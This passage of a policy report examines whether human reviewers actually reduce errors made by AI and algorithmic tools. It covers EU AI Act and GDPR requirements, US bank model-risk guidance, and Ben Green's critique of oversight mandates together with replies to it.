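Some loss of skill may be a reasonable trade. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it.

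Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. At those rates, 100 practice colonoscopies without AI would leave adenomas undetected in about 14 more people, though studies of everyday practice have often found a smaller benefit from AI. Practising on recordings or closed cases avoids this harm.

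### Dividing oversight into layers

The individual reviewer can't do all of this work. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight, which an insurer might set up as follows:

| Layer | Person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Investigator | Overrides a false fraud flag on one claim |
| Systemic | Model owner | Finds that the tool often misreads motorcycle claims, and retrains it |
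| Compliance | Compliance officer | Orders a correction when the tool breaches a rule or contract |

People in each layer watch for problems, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They can also pass a problem to another layer. At Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, an investigator who noticed that the software had averaged someone's wages over weeks they hadn't worked could clear that person. To protect thousands of others, the investigator also had to reach someone with the authority to change the calculation.

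An organisation can check some of the framework's conditions in advance. Overseers need access to the right information, and must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can take in the time available. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits lacked the right information because nobody told them why an application had a high score.

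Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a gap in the plan: two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The exercise didn't measure whether using the template reduces errors. Extra layers of oversight could also make a system look safer than it is. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, though evidence that the person reduces its risks is limited.

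## What laws and supervisors require

European law will soon require human review for many risk tools, while American bank supervisors mostly issue non-binding guidance. Both the law and the guidance cover the model and the appointment of a reviewer in some detail, but they include much less on whether the reviewer reduces errors.

### Which tools the EU AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its main duties for risk tools have not started yet. They will apply to two groups of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

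Makers and users of stand-alone systems originally had until August 2026 to comply, and makers and users of AI in products had until August 2027. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

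| Tool | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's credit score for individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| An agency's tool for granting or reclaiming benefits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A sepsis alert sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| An insurer's fraud check on car claims | Probably not | No date |

The last row follows from the wording of the AI Act. The Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes fraud detection. The Act therefore probably doesn't require the insurer in the earlier examples to have a reviewer for its tool, even though a false accusation of fraud can do a lot of harm.

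As passed in 2024, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Tools for public authorities were not exempt but got a longer deadline. The exemption is understandable as a transition rule, but it gives makers of old models a reason not to redesign them.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces part of the text. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee the system must be able to:

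- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

Some of these would have helped the Dutch officials who had to review childcare benefits without knowing the reasons for a high score.

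But Article 14 doesn't rule out a reviewer who has every ability on the list and still adds errors, like the one in the earlier example who almost tripled the errors of a very accurate tool. It includes a warning about accepting too much of a tool's advice but none about rejecting too much, although rejecting good advice was the bigger problem in several of the experiments.

The duty on automation bias is also limited to making it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one despite a warning. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists but would struggle to check whether overseers are aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define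 when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system well enough.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to agree lets through 1% of false matches and rejects 19% of true ones. The rule reduces false alarms but increases misses, which seems right when a false match could get somebody arrested. If both checkers are looking at the same blurred photograph, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will catch fewer false matches.

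### What users and makers must monitor

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the maker's instructions. According to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* adds that deployers who control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that fed a sepsis model incomplete oxygen readings could breach this rule even if the model was sound.

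The user must also monitor how the system works and tell the maker about problems. A user who has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and inform the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

Users must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but some monitoring checks require keeping them longer. A lender that defines default over 12 months would have to keep its records for at least 12 months to find out whether its scores were right.

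Article 72 of the AI Act requires the maker to plan how it will monitor a system after sale and to systematically collect data on its performance throughout its life. The monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This would matter for a product like Epic's first sepsis model. But the Act doesn't specify the measures, the alarm limits or how often to check. The maker also depends on its customers for data on outcomes, and a hospital that never compares alerts with diagnoses has no useful data to send.

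Retraining can shift these duties from one organisation to another. Osborne Clarke's text defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Planned retraining can therefore go ahead without a new assessment, much as it can under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. A hospital that rebuilt a bought model in a way the maker had not planned could legally become its maker and take on all of a maker's duties. The amended Article 25 then requires the original maker to help, for instance by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it tends to fail.

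Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small companies.

### A weaker duty to train staff

From February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required makers and users of all AI systems, risky or not, to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the July 2026 regulation, they must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and no longer have to aim for a sufficient level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

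*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, says they rolled back nothing already in force. This seems inconsistent with the change to Article 4, which had been in force for more than a year.

The change may not matter much for error rates, because there is little evidence that general lessons about AI help reviewers catch a particular tool's mistakes. The training duty in Article 26 is more relevant, and the July regulation didn't amend it. But that duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the AI Act doesn't require a lender to train reviewers to check its credit scores.

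### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan application is a standard example.

The three exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

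Human review can reduce error more easily when it covers only contested decisions, if the software is wrong more often in those cases. Suppose a lender's software is right about 98% of all applicants but only 80% of those who contest the result. By the override condition, a reviewer who sees every case must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who sees only contested cases must be just over 4 times as likely. The disadvantage is that people who don't contest a decision get no review, and in Michigan many people wrongly accused of benefit fraud never appealed.

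The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, since an organisation might avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018. The guidelines don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. They don't require the reviewer to be right more often than the software.

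In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another part of the loophole by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to pay. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA gave them the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. Without the ruling, the applicant couldn't get those details from either company, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

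After this judgment, a refusal can still fall under Article 22 even if a lender's employee reads the score and signs the refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. But the Court of Justice did not say what percentage of decisions must match the score for a lender to be drawing "strongly" on it. Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because a lender might have made the same decision without the score. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge usually agreed with the tool even without seeing its advice. A lender could measure its reliance by hiding the score in a random sample of applications and comparing those decisions with the rest.

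In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. Such an explanation could help an applicant spot a wrong entry that a reviewer working from the same file might miss.

### American guidance on bank models

Three American agencies supervise most of the banking system's use of models: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their joint 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter document, SR 26-2.

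The Federal Reserve's text describes three parts of validation, the process of checking whether a model works as expected:

- Assessing conceptual soundness means examining the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, for example predicted and actual defaults.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as customers, products and markets change.

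A bank should usually validate a model before first using it. If the bank can't wait, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to be honest about it and enough influence to get it fixed. These are good criteria for any reviewer, but effective challenge is a review of the model, not of individual cases. A bank could have excellent experts challenging its credit model while its underwriters routinely overrule sound scores.

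The 2011 guidance addressed that problem by telling banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how overridden cases turned out. It treated frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. SR 26-2 doesn't mention overrides, which makes it less useful than the 2011 guidance for finding out whether human review works. It does recommend using outcomes analysis to evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies on that judgment. This would cover an expert's guess built into a formula, but not an underwriter's decision on one loan.

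The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, so a bank that copied the matching rule behind Michigan's false fraud findings could probably treat that rule as outside the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew older guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

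Generative AI and AI agents are also outside SR 26-2, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that uses a language model to rate loan applications must therefore decide for itself which controls it needs. According to *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, the 2011 guidance suited language models badly, but removing it without a replacement creates a risk.

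The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about managing the risks of models, including generative AI and agents. As of 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described this request for information as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### A framework for bank examiners

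The OCC partly filled the gap on its own on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The title of the bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not only AI that is smarter than people. The framework is meant mainly for generative AI and agents, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the OCC's approach to human control. It distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop, who has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Practical ability matters because someone watching thousands of payments a minute may be authorized to stop one but have no chance of noticing it. The choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop can depend on how much harm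 a mistake could do, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles.

For performance monitoring, the framework suggests adjusting measures, alarm limits and reporting to the risk and to how quickly the system changes. Monitoring can cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that handles 99.9% of transfers correctly could still empty a customer's account while barely changing its average performance.

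The OCC advises examiners to judge risk by consequences rather than technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. But the degree of human oversight can also affect a system's risk classification, so a bank might get a lower classification by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

The framework creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and most of its advice is about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks will probably still read it closely because it shows what an examiner might ask. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and two other top American regulators have also been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether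 they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a set of questions and risk tiers for their own examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### The rules compared

| | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | SR 26-2 | OCC examiner framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, since 2018 | No | No |
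| Model testing | Maker must test before sale | Not specified | Validation, usually before first use | Scaled to the risk |
| Monitoring | Required of maker and user | Not specified | Recommended, with outcomes analysis | Averages and rare serious failures |
| Reviewer training | Required | Not specified, though guidelines call for competence | Not covered for case reviewers | No set standard |
| Power to override | Required | Human intervention on request, under some exceptions | Not covered | Approval beforehand, or a practical ability to intervene |
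| Proof that review works | Oversight must be "effective", with no set test | None | None for decisions on cases | Evidence that controls work, as a consideration |

The OCC framework comes closest to addressing whether human review reduces error. It lists human review among a bank's controls, and one of its six pillars is evidence that controls keep operating effectively. An examiner could reasonably ask a bank to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they add, but the bank could reasonably reply that nobody requires it to know whether they do.

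### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence is against this. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often override it when it is right.

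He also argues that an ineffective safeguard is worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. Officials adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, and when it fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using such scores, partly because judges are free to disagree with them, though it had no evidence that judges could tell wrong scores from right ones. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits.

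Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify the need for one in that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A basic test of oversight need not be expensive. Suppose an agency gives its reviewers 1,000 closed cases in which the tool was right 900 times. If they correct *b* of its errors and spoil *s* of its right answers, the net gain is *b* − *s*, with a 95% margin of error of roughly

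1.96 × √(*b* + *s*)

If reviewers correct 50 cases and spoil 20, the gain is 30, give or take 16, which is decent evidence that they help. If they spoil 45 instead, the gain is 5, give or take 19, which is too uncertain to show whether they help. At ten minutes a case, the test would take about 167 hours. It would have the usual weaknesses, because closed cases suffer from selective labels and people may be more careful when they know they are in a test. The agency should also use several reviewers, because one person's results are a poor guide to how others would do.

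Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar complaint about AI agents: users are told in policies and products to review, audit and double-check, but they mostly lack the means to do this well, and hardly anybody asks whether good oversight of a given system is possible. Their remedy differs from Green's. They want developers and employers to design agents and work routines that support the overseer's judgment and maintain the overseer's skills.

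### Replies to Green

Green's view of reviewers could be too bleak. In the child-protection trial and the trade credit experiment described earlier, people with a risk tool and room to use their own judgment did well. These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not the case for his remedy, since they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. An agency still shouldn't assume that its own staff will do as well, because bail judges in one large city had a poor record.

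Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but thinks institutions can allow for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he points out that democracies have long given power to officials they don't fully trust. They limit how long officials serve, make them decide in groups and require them to give reasons. He proposes applying the same principles to people who oversee AI. His proposal is plausible, and the child-protection teams did decide in groups, but nobody has shown that such measures would fix the problems Green describes.

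Others object that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it and treating the person affected with dignity. Someone about to lose their benefits may want to be heard by a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. But these roles are a weak defence of a law that promises safety. The three also warn against adding a person just to make up for a machine's faults, and want policymakers to decide what the person is for and regulate the whole system accordingly.

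The hardest problem for Green's proposal is that, until an agency has proof, it carries on with its existing process, which is often unaided human judgment that nobody has tested either. That judgment is often no better than a simple formula, so blocking a tool can also cause errors, though they are less visible because there is no new system to blame. A strict rule could even prevent agencies from gathering the evidence it requires. The child-protection trial was able to show a fall in injuries only because an agency let its staff use the tool on real families before anyone knew whether it would help. Green's rule would need an exception for limited trials of that kind, and would need to hold the existing process to the same test.
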